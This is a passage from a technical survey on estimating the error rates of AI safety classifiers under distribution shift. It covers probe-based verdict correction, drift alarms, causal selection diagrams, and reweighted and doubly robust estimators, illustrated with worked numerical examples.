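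The simplest baseline is to trust every verdict. For IBM's Granite Guardian, this would be right 58% of the time, while GPT-5.4, given instructions and ten labelled examples, judged the verdicts correctly 84% of the time. The best gains for the two stronger classifiers were 11 and 14 points. These figures are averages, and results varied a good deal between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, the best-performing version improved on the baseline in only 6 of the 13 datasets.

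With only two possible verdicts, predicting whether a verdict is right amounts to predicting the true label. The predictor is therefore a second safety classifier, and its own error rates may change on new data. Some of the gain is probably because GPT-5.4 is more capable than a two-billion-parameter guardrail.

GPT-5.4 returned verdicts without probabilities, so Faulkner and colleagues measured calibration on smaller predictors. Across 15 pairings of predictor and classifier, calibration error on unseen datasets ranged from 0.206 to 0.354. In the best pairing, averaging the predicted probabilities could misestimate accuracy by as much as 21 percentage points on a typical dataset, although overconfidence on some items might offset underconfidence on others. Assuming that every verdict from the same classifier is correct gives a calibration error of 0.307, so the predictor reduced the error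 by only about a third.

The second system uses the classifier's internal state. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, note that a pass can be wrong only if the item is harmful, and a flag only if it is harmless. They therefore train one probe to estimate the chance of error for passed items and another for flagged items, and reverse any verdict that is more likely wrong than right. They tested the method on three classifiers and two datasets. An LLM judge supplied the true labels under a written policy, and it agreed with the datasets' human labels on 92% to 93% of items.

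Agreement with the judge rose in all six combinations. The largest rise was from 78.7% to 92.0%, for a classifier called Beaver on one dataset. The method caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had passed. The change in FPR ranged from -5.3 to +7.0 points. Separate probes for the two verdicts gave better agreement than a single shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons.

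The probes' calibration error was only 0.011 to 0.014, far lower than CorrectGuard's, but Sandoval and Topcu measured it on held-out items from the same distribution as the training data. Comparing the two figures therefore gives little indication of which method would be better calibrated after a shift. As long as the probes remain calibrated, their average outputs estimate the share of passed items that are harmful and the share of flagged items that are harmless. These shares and the flag rate determine FNR and FPR. Sandoval and Topcu state that this result holds "within calibration, not through drift".

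The probes can also serve as an alarm for drift. The test used simulated traffic and gradually added items from a category of harm that was not in the probes' training data. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic. It also gave false alarms in 14 of 90 streams without drift. A simpler monitor that compared the classifier's raw scores detected the drift in all 100 runs too, slightly later but with no false alarms.

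An alarm based on ATC went off in all 90 streams without drift, because the share of low-confidence items rose from 6.1% during setup to 7.3% in later traffic of the same kind. After their own alarm goes off, Sandoval and Topcu collect fresh labels, 300 at a time, and refit the probes. In 79 of 100 simulated episodes, this brought both missed harm and false alarms back to within 5 points of their earlier levels.

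### Why a good ranking does not give a correct error rate

Faulkner and colleagues conclude that CorrectGuard is useful for ranking verdicts but not necessarily for estimating overall accuracy. Their predictors separated right verdicts from wrong ones with AUROCs from 0.554 to 0.781. With the best predictor for each classifier, an operator could keep 37.5% to 52.0% of the verdicts at a 15% error rate and send the rest for further review.

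Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, whereas an error estimate depends on their values. Suppose a predictor gives 800 verdicts a 90% chance of being right and another 200 a 60% chance, but only 75% and 35% are actually right. The order is correct, so a reviewer with time for 200 items should read the second group. But the average score implies an accuracy of 84%, and the true accuracy is 67%. A shift can distort the scores in this way without changing their order, and unlabelled data would not show the distortion.

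FNR is especially sensitive to such distortions because usually only a small share of passed items are harmful. In the source table, 2.7% of the 740 passed items are harmful. If a predictor estimated this share at 5.4%, it would be off by less than three percentage points, but the estimated number of misses would double from 20 to 40 and the estimated FNR would rise from 10% to 18.2%.

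## What does a causal diagram say about which error rates carry over?

In the example above, a flag rate of 50% implied an FNR of 3.8% under covariate shift and 10% under label shift. To choose between such assumptions, an analyst has to know something about how the data were generated. The analyst can draw that knowledge as a causal diagram and use it to work out which quantities stay fixed. An error rate carries over from source to target if the diagram has no open path from the things that changed to that error rate.

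### Structural causal models and selection diagrams

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything that the model leaves out. For the moderated chat service in the first section, with $i$ for the writer's intent, $x$ for the text, $y$ for the harm label and $v$ for the verdict, the equations are

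$$i = u_I, \qquad x = g(i, u_X), \qquad y = h(x, u_Y), \qquad v = f(x).$$

The causal diagram has an arrow to each variable from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation, except the noise term. The analyst does not need to know the functions $g$ and $h$, but she does claim that certain variables are absent from the equations. For example, intent is absent from the equation for $y$, so two people who send the same text have the same chance of a harmful label, whatever they intended. If an unrecorded common cause links the noise terms of two variables, the diagram also needs a two-headed arrow between those variables.

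A selection diagram describes two populations at once. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) first proposed it in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, mainly for carrying experimental results over to new settings, though they noted that it also applies to learning without experiments. A selection node $S$ points at a variable if the function that determines the variable, or the distribution of its noise, might differ between the populations. If $S$ points at every variable, the two populations may have nothing in common, and the source data are no help.

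We can treat $S$ as a variable that equals $s$ in the source population and $t$ in the target. The target probability $P_t(y\mid x)$ is then $P(y\mid x, S=t)$, and it is the same in both populations exactly when $y$ is independent of $S$ given $x$. We can find such independences from the diagram using a test called d-separation.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. The variables in between, and which of them the analyst conditions on (holds fixed), determine whether the two variables depend on each other along that path.

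In the **chain** intent → text → verdict, malicious writers trigger more flags, so intent and verdict are correlated. But writers who send the same text get the same verdict whatever their intent, so conditioning on the text, the middle variable, blocks the path.

In the **fork** verdict ← text → label, the verdict and the label are correlated because both depend on the text. The classifier would be useless without this correlation. Conditioning on the text, the middle variable, again blocks the path, so the correlation vanishes. For example, if annotators disagree about a particular prompt, the classifier's verdict doesn't help predict which of them will call it harmful.

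A **collider** is a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Unlike other variables on a path, it blocks the path until the analyst conditions on it or on one of its effects. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two coin tosses, which are normally independent. Suppose a witness reports that at least one coin landed tails. If the first coin shows heads, the second must be tails. The report is a common effect of both tosses, and conditioning on it makes them dependent.

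If a set of variables blocks every path between two other variables, those two are independent given the set, whatever functions the equations use.

Colliders explain why using more variables can make an estimate worse. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) gives the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which is missing from the data, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescribing habits also differ between hospitals, so the path is cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← $S$. A hospital's prescribing habits therefore affect the share of aspirin users who have cancer, though not the share of all patients who do.

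A moderation team could make the same mistake with verified accounts. Suppose that on each of two services, half of the users are security professionals, and that 2% of professionals' requests and 10% of everyone else's are harmful. The base rate is then 6% on both services. The source service has verified 80% of professionals and 20% of the others, so 3.6% of requests from its verified accounts are harmful. The target service has verified 80% of both groups, so the rate among its verified accounts is 6%. The base rate among verified accounts therefore does not carry over, although the overall base rate would.

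### When a source quantity carries over

The transport condition follows directly. If conditioning on $A$ blocks every path from $S$ to $B$, then

$$P_t(B \mid A) = P(B\mid A, S=t) = P(B \mid A, S=s) = P_s(B \mid A),$$

as long as the values of $A$ in question occur in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim call a result that needs no recalculation *directly transportable*, and Subbaswamy and colleagues call a predictor with this property *stable*.

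Each error rate is the probability of one variable given another, and it carries over if the given variable blocks every path in the diagram from $S$ to the other variable. FNR and FPR are probabilities of the verdict given the label, while precision is the probability of the label given the verdict. The same test applies to the probability of harm given the text, which carries over if the text blocks every path from $S$ to the label.

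A quantity that fails the test sometimes passes once we condition on another variable. In the example of short and long prompts, suppose that the only change is in how often people send long ones, so that $S$ has an arrow to length and length has an arrow to the text. Conditioning on length then blocks every path from $S$. The FNR at each length and the share of harmful items at each length both carry over, and the adjusted FNR of 17.5% required both. If attackers have also changed how they write long prompts, $S$ has an arrow to the text as well, and conditioning on length is no longer enough.

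### Which way the arrow points

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, which predicts a cause from its effect. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and a program has to infer the intended digit from that image.

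Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest a practical test: ask whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. A dermatologist who calls a mole "suspicious" on sight might have said something else about an altered photograph, so predicting the dermatologist's opinion is causal. A biopsy result would have been the same, so predicting it is anticausal, even if the photographs are identical.

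Safety labels can also be either a cause or an effect of the text. If annotators read a prompt and apply a written policy, editing the prompt can change the label, so the text causes the label. If a company hires a red team to write attacks and records everything the team writes as harmful, the label comes from the assignment and the text is its effect, so editing a prompt afterwards doesn't change the label. A benchmark that pools many datasets may well contain both kinds. Labels from moderators who look at an account's history as well as the message are a mixed case, like the radiology reports that Castro and colleagues mention, which may draw on blood tests as well as the scan.

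The causal direction matters because of a principle that Schölkopf and colleagues call independence of mechanism and input. The process that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how common each cause is, so if either the process or the frequency of causes changes, there is no particular reason to expect the other to change too. This principle is the usual reason for drawing $S$ at the cause and leaving it off the effect. It is plausible for a biological process but seems weaker for moderation, where a new filter can change both the number of attackers and the way they write, and unfamiliar traffic can lead a team to revise its policy.

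The same principle suggests when unlabelled data can help. The distribution of texts may contain information about which texts are harmful in anticausal prediction, but not in causal prediction. This is why the flag rate alone could recover the new base rate under label shift. Schölkopf and colleagues looked for this asymmetry in published results on training with additional unlabelled data. In regression tasks, the extra data reduced error on all seven datasets they had classed as anticausal or confounded (p = 0.016), but made no significant difference across nine causal ones (p = 0.65). This evidence is suggestive at best, because they classified the datasets by their own judgement and the samples are small. It also concerns training rather than the estimation of error rates.

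### Four diagrams for a safety classifier

The diagrams below differ in where the label comes from and what has changed. As in the first section, none has a selection node at the verdict.

```
Texts change, and annotators judge harm from the text

    [S] ──► text ──► harm label
              └────► verdict

Intent changes, and the label is the intent

    [S] ──► harmful intent ──► text ──► verdict

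The labelling rule changes

            text ──► harm label ◄── [S]
              └────► verdict

Texts and the labelling rule both change

    [S] ──► text ──► harm label ◄── [S]
              └────► verdict
```

Applying the transport condition to each gives the following table.

| What changes | FNR | FPR | Precision | Probability of harm given the text | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | No | No | No | **Yes** | No |
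| Intent, which is the label | **Yes** | **Yes** | No | No | No |
| Labelling rule | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| Texts and labelling rule | No | No | No | No | No |

Take the FNR when intent changes. Splitting it up by text gives

$$\mathrm{FNR}_t = \sum_x P(v=0 \mid x, y=1, S=t)\; P(x \mid y=1, S=t).$$

The text alone determines the verdict, so in either population the first factor is 1 if $f(x)=0$ and 0 otherwise. The only path from $S$ to the text runs through the label, and conditioning on $y=1$ blocks it, so the second factor is also the same in both populations, $P(x\mid y=1, S=t) = P(x\mid y=1, S=s)$. Therefore $\mathrm{FNR}_t = \mathrm{FNR}_s$. The same argument with $y=0$ shows that the FPR is unchanged too. The argument fails for precision because $S$ has a direct arrow to the label, which conditioning on the verdict cannot block.

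When the distribution of texts changes, the path from $S$ through the text to the verdict stays open after conditioning on the label, so FNR and FPR can change. Precision can change too, because the verdict is an effect of the text, and conditioning on it doesn't block the path from $S$ through the text to the label. Precision stayed at 69.2% in the earlier calculation under covariate shift only because that calculation treated the verdict as the whole input. In the example of short and long prompts, the shift that raises the FNR to 17.5% also lowers precision to 67.3%.

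"No" in the table means that the number could change, but the diagram doesn't imply that it must. For example, the stricter policy in the first section raised the FNR but left precision unchanged, because the new rule happened not to affect any flagged items. When the labelling rule changes, only the flag rate is guaranteed to stay the same. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy without explicit assumptions about how the rule changed, and say that relabelling some of the data may be necessary.

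Some quantities can still carry over when a diagram has several selection nodes. For example, if annotators judge harm from the text alone, the probability of harm given the text carries over even when $S$ points at intent, length and the text.

The "yes" entries for intent assume that harmful intent is a single, uniform category. Suppose that amateurs write 90% of harmful source prompts and experts write the other 10%, and that the classifier misses 5% of the amateurs' attacks and 55% of the experts'. The FNR is 10%. If the service bans most of the amateurs, so that experts write half of the harmful prompts, the FNR rises to 30%. The ban lowers the base rate, as label shift would, but it also changes the mix of writers within the harmful class. In the diagram, $S$ now points at the type of writer, which influences both the label and the text. Neither the FNR nor the probability of harm given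 the text carries over, because the path through the type of writer stays open whether we condition on the label or on the text.

Medicine provides a limited test of the theory. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* reanalyses 1,170 validations of 342 models for heart disease. If diagnosis is anticausal and prognosis causal, AUROC should vary less between settings for diagnostic models than for prognostic ones. The variance of its relative change was indeed about 8 times smaller for diagnostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). However, only 16 of the validations involved diagnostic models, and the data did not allow the corresponding test for predicted probabilities. The paper also notes that the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic models vary with how common the disease is. A changing mix of mild and severe cases would have that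 effect, just as a changing mix of amateurs and experts does for a safety classifier.

### Three classifiers in a new population

A classifier built only on the causes of the label can be far from the best choice. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024) show this in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* with an artificial example that has two source populations, one target population and only binary variables.

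The label has ten causes. It equals 1 if an odd number of them equal 1, except that noise reverses it 20% of the time. A feature $W$ records whether the noise reversed the label, but the record is wrong 1% of the time in one source, 2% in the other and 50% in the target. Another feature, $Z$, copies the label 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise. Selection nodes point at the ten causes and at $W$, but not at the label or $Z$.

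| Classifier | Error, source 1 | Error, source 2 | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Uses the causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Uses $Z$, an effect of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

These are the published figures. The published equations give slightly different values, such as 2% instead of 4% in the top row and 4.5% to 5% in the bottom row, but the result of the comparison is the same.

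The classifier that uses $W$ is nearly perfect in both sources but no better than guessing in the target, where $W$ is a coin toss, so its good results in two populations did not predict its failure in a third. The classifier that uses only the causes can't detect the noise, so it is wrong 20% of the time everywhere. The classifier that uses $Z$ can be wrong only when $Z$ copies $W$, which happens 10% of the time, so its error rate cannot exceed 10% however much $W$ changes. It is much more accurate than the classifier that uses only the causes, and nearly as stable.

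Whether a classifier should use a feature therefore depends more on whether the mechanism that produces the feature stays the same than on whether the feature causes the label. For instance, a monitor that reads the commands an AI agent runs uses effects of a harmful instruction. Its accuracy may fall less than that of a monitor that reads only the instruction, provided the agent still turns instructions into commands in the same way.

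The transport condition alone would not have picked out $Z$, because an open path runs from $S$ through $W$ to $Z$ and the error rate therefore fails the test. The diagram doesn't show that the influence along this path is small. Limits on the strength of such influences can help bound quantities that do not carry over, which a later section covers. The FNR can also change while the overall error rate stays constant. For the classifier that uses only the causes, the equations imply an FNR of 23.7% in the first source and 20% in the target.

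### What a diagram adds to the name of a shift

"Covariate shift" and "label shift" describe a world with two variables, and some common changes fit neither. Suppose that annotators read whole conversations but the classifier reads a shortened version, and that the target service shortens conversations more drastically. The diagram is

```
    harm label ◄── conversation ──► shortened text ──► verdict

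▲

[S]
```

The classifier's inputs change, as under covariate shift. But the shortened text is a collider, so conditioning on it opens a path from $S$ through the conversation to the label. For example, the same 500 words may be an entire harmless conversation in the source and the harmless ending of a harmful one in the target. The probability of harm given the text the classifier reads therefore doesn't carry over, although the base rate and the probability of harm given the full conversation do. The diagram also suggests recording the full conversation.

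Castro and colleagues call this kind of change acquisition shift, after scanners that produce different images of the same anatomy. Manifestation shift is their term for a disease taking a different physical form in the new population. For a safety classifier, the equivalent is attackers who want the same things as before but phrase them differently. In the diagram where the label is the intent, $S$ then points at the text, and neither FNR nor the probability of harm given the text carries over. An analyst who knew only that "the attackers have changed" could easily mistake this for label shift.

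A diagram can also show how the source data were selected. Castro and colleagues warn that inclusion in curated benchmarks may depend on both the input and the label. If the curators of a safety benchmark drop prompts whose wording and label seem to conflict, inclusion is a collider, and everyone who uses the benchmark conditions on it. The classifier will probably perform better on the benchmark than on unfiltered traffic from the same source, even without any shift.

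The analyst has to supply the arrows, because data alone may not determine their direction. With only two variables, there is no conditional independence to test, and Schölkopf and colleagues note that models with the arrow in either direction can fit the same data unless the analyst restricts the form of the equations. Placing the selection nodes is even harder, because the analyst has to know which mechanisms two populations share. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this is more demanding than drawing a diagram for one population. Ploddi and colleagues report that developers of clinical models rarely use causal methods such as selection diagrams, perhaps because few developers know about them. Castro and colleagues see the often unclear assumptions as the main difficulty, and they value diagrams mainly because other researchers can see the assumptions and dispute them.

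## How is an error rate adjusted for measured differences between source and target?

If a causal diagram shows that a few recorded variables account for the difference between source and target, the analyst can estimate the classifier's error rate at each value of those variables in the source, then average those rates, weighting each by how common that value is in the target. Epidemiologists call this standardisation. It requires no target labels, only the right variables, accurate records of them, and enough labelled source items at each value.

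### An example with two groups of languages

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled source items, 80% of them in English. Of the English items, 10% are harmful, and the classifier misses 5% of those. Of the items in other languages, 20% are harmful, and the classifier misses 30% of those. Only 40% of the target items are in English.

| | English | Other languages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source items | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
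| Harmful | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Harmful and passed | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Target items | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Harmful (expected) | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Harmful and passed (expected) | 2 | 36 | 38 |

The FNR is 16/120, or 13.3%, in the source and 38/160, or 23.75%, in the target.

The FNR is an average over harmful items, so each group's FNR should be weighted by its share of the target's harmful items. Other languages make up 60% of the target items but 75% of the harmful ones, so the correct weights are 25% and 75%, and the target FNR is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 30% = 23.75%. Weighting by shares of all traffic gives 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%, which is too low. Traffic shares gave the right answer in the earlier example of short and long prompts only because harm was equally common at both lengths. For the FPR, the weights are the groups' shares of harmless items, here 43% and 57%.

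With $z$ for the language group, the calculation is

$$\mathrm{FNR}_t = \frac{\sum_z P_t(z)\,P_s\big(Y=1,\ f(X)=0 \mid z\big)}{\sum_z P_t(z)\,P_s\big(Y=1 \mid z\big)} = \frac{0.4\times 0.005+0.6\times 0.06}{0.4\times 0.1+0.6\times 0.2} = \frac{0.038}{0.16}.$$

### What has to stay the same

*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the target FNR is identifiable under the two conditions from the first section (a stable relation between covariates and outcome, and overlap). Some target items must also be harmful, because otherwise the FNR's denominator would be zero.

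Their method can pool several labelled datasets, as long as each kind of target item appears in at least one of them. A developer could therefore use one English and one Hindi test set for a bilingual service. But pooling still requires the first condition, which would fail if the two test sets defined harm differently, as the benchmarks in Hu's study did.

What the first condition requires depends on the covariates. If they are the whole input, it requires only that the probability of harm given the text be the same in source and target, because the text determines the verdict. If the only covariate is a coarse variable such as language, the verdict can still vary within each language group. Harm and verdict must then have the same joint distribution in source and target within each group, so the share of harmful items and the FNR must both be the same.

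The coarse condition can easily fail when the other one holds. Suppose the 200 source items in other languages are mostly Spanish, the 600 target items in other languages are mostly Swahili, and the classifier misses half of the harmful items among those 600. If annotators apply the same policy to every text, the probability of harm given the text is unchanged. If 20% of the 600 items are still harmful, the true target FNR is 62/160, or 38.75%, but adjusting for "English or other" would give 23.75%.

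Adjusting for the whole text makes it easier to believe that comparable source and target texts have the same error rate, but it makes overlap very hard to achieve, since few target texts have a close match in the source. Adjusting only for language makes overlap easier to achieve, but texts in the same language can still differ in ways that affect the error rate. Analysts usually adjust for something in between, either a handful of variables or a numerical summary of the text.

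The input can be summarised by the classifier's own score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* that the probability of harm at a given score can differ between source and target even when the probability given the full input does not. To correct for this, their method, STEAM, reweights the labelled source items to resemble the target before estimating the probability of the outcome at each score. It then averages those probabilities over the unlabelled target data to estimate both FNR and FPR. They illustrate it on an algorithm that identifies rheumatoid arthritis in hospital records.

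*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) allows the covariates to include information that the classifier doesn't see. In the earlier example of a classifier that reads shortened conversations, the analyst could model harm from the full conversations and apply that model to the target, even though the probability of harm given the shortened text differs between source and target.

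### Three estimators

The analyst can count items in a table when there are only two groups, but with many covariates, most combinations contain too few items for this, so she has to fit a model. Steingrimsson and colleagues give three estimators of sensitivity, which is one minus the FNR. The versions here estimate the FNR instead, so they use $1-f(X)$, which equals 1 for items that the classifier passes.

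The first estimator uses an **outcome model**, $\hat m(x)$, which predicts the probability of harm from the covariates. The analyst fits it to the labelled source items and applies it to the unlabelled target items:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FNR}}_{\mathrm{out}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{target}} (1-f(X_j))\,\hat m(X_j)}{\sum_{\text{target}} \hat m(X_j)}.$$

This is the formula CBPE uses, except that the probabilities come from a separate outcome model instead of the classifier's own confidence. The method requires a correct outcome model, even when the classifier is inaccurate. For text, finding a correct outcome model is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

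The second estimator uses **inverse-odds weights**. The analyst pools the two samples and trains a model to predict which one each item came from. An item's weight is its probability of coming from the target divided by its probability of coming from the source. In the example, with 1,000 items from each, the pooled sample contains 400 target and 800 source items in English, so English items get a weight of 0.5. Items in other languages get a weight of 600/200, or 3. The estimator is then a weighted count of labelled source items:

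$$\widehat{\mathrm{FNR}}_{\mathrm{w}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{source}} \hat w(X_i)\,(1-f(X_i))\,Y_i}{\sum_{\text{source}} \hat w(X_i)\,Y_i} = \frac{0.5\times 4+3\times 12}{0.5\times 80+3\times 40} = \frac{38}{160}.$$

The relative sizes of the two samples don't matter, because they scale every weight equally. With 10,000 target items, the weights would be 5 and 30, and the factor of ten would cancel. The weight model needs no harm labels, so the analyst can also train it on all the unlabelled source traffic, as STEAM does. But even with correct weights, weighting uses the labels inefficiently, as Morrison and colleagues note.

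The third estimator is **doubly robust**. It starts from the outcome model's totals for the target and corrects them with the model's weighted errors on the source, where the labels are known:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FNR}}_{\mathrm{dr}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{target}} (1-f(X_j))\,\hat m(X_j) + \sum_{\text{source}} \hat w(X_i)\,(1-f(X_i))\,(Y_i-\hat m(X_i))}{\sum_{\text{target}} \hat m(X_j) + \sum_{\text{source}} \hat w(X_i)\,(Y_i-\hat m(X_i))}.$$

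The estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges on the true FNR as the samples grow, if either the outcome model or the weights are correct. If the outcome model is correct, its errors average out to zero whatever the weights, so the correction vanishes. If it is wrong but the weights are correct, the correction removes its errors.

The language example shows both cases. With language as the only covariate, the outcome model consists of two probabilities for each language group: that an item is harmful, and that it is both harmful and passed. An analyst could get the outcome model wrong by ignoring language and using the source averages of 12% and 1.6% for every item. She could also get the weights wrong by giving every source item a weight of 1.

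| Outcome model | Weights | Harmful and passed | Harmful | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 38 + 0 | 160 + 0 | 23.75% |
| Ignores language | Correct | 16 + 22 | 120 + 40 | 23.75% |
| Correct | All equal to 1 | 38 + 0 | 160 + 0 | 23.75% |
| Ignores language | All equal to 1 | 16 + 0 | 120 + 0 | 13.3% |

The second number in each sum is the correction. In the second row, the outcome model predicts 24 harmful source items in other languages and 96 in English, but the actual counts are 40 and 80. The correction to the harmful total is 3 × 16 − 0.5 × 16, or 40 items. In the last row, both models ignore language, and the estimate is the unadjusted source FNR.

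Morrison and colleagues also show that, for error measures that are simple averages, the doubly robust estimator's remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two mediocre models can still give a good estimate. The analyst can therefore use flexible machine-learning models, which converge too slowly for the usual confidence intervals to be valid with either of the other estimators. Very flexible models also require sample splitting, which means fitting them on one part of the data and computing the estimate on another.

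Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model, but it doesn't help if the conditions fail. Even if both models described the source data and the language shares perfectly in the Swahili example, all three estimators would give 23.75% instead of 38.75%. Steingrimsson, Morrison and their colleagues illustrate their estimators on lung cancer screening, where the covariates are a modest number of patient characteristics. None of these papers tests the estimators on a safety classifier.

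### Which variables to adjust for

The error rate needs to be adjusted for a variable if the variable is distributed differently in source and target and the error rate varies with it. Steingrimsson and colleagues (2021) call a variable that the error rate varies with a prediction error modifier. Language is one in the example. If the classifier missed 5% of harmful items in every language, the FNR would be 5% whatever the mix of languages, and it would not need adjusting for language.

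A variable may modify one error rate and not another, or modify two in opposite directions. For example, *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) evaluates a model that detects fluid around the lungs, using a single threshold for everyone, and splits patients by whether their earlier hospital records mentioned the condition. The FNR was 37.1% for patients with an earlier mention and 47.5% for the rest, while the FPR was 5.9% and 3.2%, respectively. A larger share of patients with an earlier mention would therefore lower the overall FNR and raise the overall FPR.

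Analysts need labelled items to find the modifiers. In the language example, the FNR of 30% for other languages was estimated from only 40 harmful items, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%. Splitting the group into ten separate languages would leave about four harmful items in each. An analyst who tests dozens of variables on so few items will mistake some chance differences for modifiers and miss some real ones. The variables must also be available for unlabelled target items. Prompt length is available for every item, but attack style isn't, because nobody has yet established which target items are attacks.

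Adjusting for every available variable is not a safe alternative, because some of them may be colliders. The earlier example of verified accounts shows how much error this can add. Suppose security professionals make up half of the users on both services. The source service has verified 80% of professionals and 20% of other users, while the target service has verified 80% of both groups. The classifier misses 40% of harmful requests from professionals and 10% of those from other users. Every 1,000 requests include 10 harmful ones from professionals, of which the classifier misses 4, and 50 from other users, of which it misses 5. The FNR is therefore 9/60, or 15%, on both services, so the unadjusted source figure is correct for the target.

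An analyst notices that verified accounts send 50% of source requests and 80% of target requests. Their FNR in the source is also about twice that of unverified accounts (23.3% against 11.4%), so verification status seems to be a prediction error modifier with a changed distribution. She gives requests from verified accounts a weight of 1.6 and the rest a weight of 0.4, and gets an FNR of 18.9%. This estimate is wrong, although the unadjusted one was correct. Verified accounts in the source mostly belong to professionals, but in the target they belong equally to both groups, and the weights don't account for this change. Adjusting for profession as well would fix the error, if the services recorded it. She could not have detected the problem from the statistics alone, because language in the earlier example also has a changed distribution and is also associated with the FNR.

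### Variables measured with error

Services often have to predict a variable such as a writer's language or profession, and they sometimes get it wrong. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) studied how such mistakes affect a related problem, training a text classifier to withstand a shift. The classifier predicted from people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles. In the training data, location was correlated with gender, and the classifier learned to use words associated with gender. The correlation was much weaker in the test data.

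Landeiro and Culotta raised a classifier's F1 from 0.79 to 0.85 by adjusting for users' recorded gender. When they deliberately corrupted the gender records, the benefit shrank quickly. With 20% of the records wrong, the standard deviation of F1 rose from 0.028 to 0.062. Errors in a variable weaken its measured correlation with other variables, so adjusting for it removes too little of the confounding.

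The same happens when estimating an FNR. Suppose that a language detector puts 20% of items in the wrong group, in both source and target, regardless of whether an item is harmful or how the classifier judges it. Half of the source items labeled "other" are then really English, compared with one in seven of the target items with that label. Weighting by the detected language gives an FNR of 16.7%, which closes only about a third of the gap between the unadjusted 13.3% and the true 23.75%. If the detector puts 5% of items in the wrong group instead, the estimate is 21.5%.

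If the detector's error rate is known, the adjustment can correct for it. Landeiro and Culotta used the error rate of a gender classifier to estimate the true correlation between gender and location, then changed some of the predicted genders until the data matched that estimate. With their best gender classifier (F1 of 0.784), this reduced the standard deviation of the location classifier's F1 from 0.064 to 0.021. With a much worse one (F1 of 0.557), it increased the standard deviation from 0.072 to 0.124. The correction also relies on an error rate measured on other data, and that rate may itself have shifted.

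### Overlap and effective sample size

Weighting makes an estimate less precise because a few items count for much more than the rest. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the language example, the weights of 0.5 and 3 give an effective sample size of 1,000²/2,000, or 500, so the 1,000 labelled items give about as much precision as 500 items drawn directly from the target. The FNR depends only on the 120 harmful items, which are equivalent to about 67 from the target. Even if the weights are exactly right, a 95% confidence interval for the adjusted FNR runs from about 13% to 35%.

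Adjusting for many variables can shrink the effective sample size to almost nothing. Suppose that each item has independent yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains code or mentions a weapon, and that each feature is present in 50% of source items and 70% of target items. Each difference is moderate, and every combination of features can occur in both populations, so overlap holds in principle. But each feature that the analyst adjusts for divides the effective sample size by 1.16. A set of 1,000 labelled items therefore has an effective sample size of about 227 with 10 features, 51 with 20, and less than one with 50.

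A text has far more than 50 features, so the model that distinguishes source from target can usually find some combination of them that separates the two almost perfectly, as happened in three of Leong's four cases. Source items then get weights near zero, except for a few that resemble the target and dominate the estimate. A later section describes a test in which importance weighting failed on text written by language models.

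Studies of other weighted methods have found similar problems. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023) compares weighted and unweighted methods under simulated covariate shifts of increasing size. Only the weighted methods continued to give conservative estimates as the shift grew, but those estimates varied widely when it was large. In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) explain that weighted prediction sets of the kind Leong used can contain the true label much less often than intended if the weights have no upper limit or are learned from data. Learned weights can overfit, and large weights make the sets' cut-off unstable.

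The usual remedy is to cap large weights, which reduces variance but introduces bias. In the language example, capping the weights at 2 raises the effective sample size from 500 to 640 and lowers the estimated FNR from 23.75% to 21.7%. The bias makes the classifier look safer than it is, because capping reduces the weight of the items it handles worst. This will often happen with safety classifiers, since they are most likely to misclassify unfamiliar items that are rare in the source.

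Another approach, proposed in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), sets the cut-off for prediction sets directly, without estimating the weights. Joshi and colleagues argue that estimating the weights can be prohibitively difficult for data such as images, and report that their method outperformed existing ones on tasks that included question answering by a language model. The method produces prediction sets, so an operator would still need another way to estimate the FNR.

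### A reweighted evaluation of chest X-ray models

Wang, Zhang and Oberst applied weighting to chest X-rays, which are almost as complex as text, to measure how well image models detect disease when a patient's history gives no clue to the diagnosis. Their test set had 20,770 images from one hospital database, with labels for 13 findings. For each image, a text model used the discharge summaries from the patient's earlier admissions to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray.

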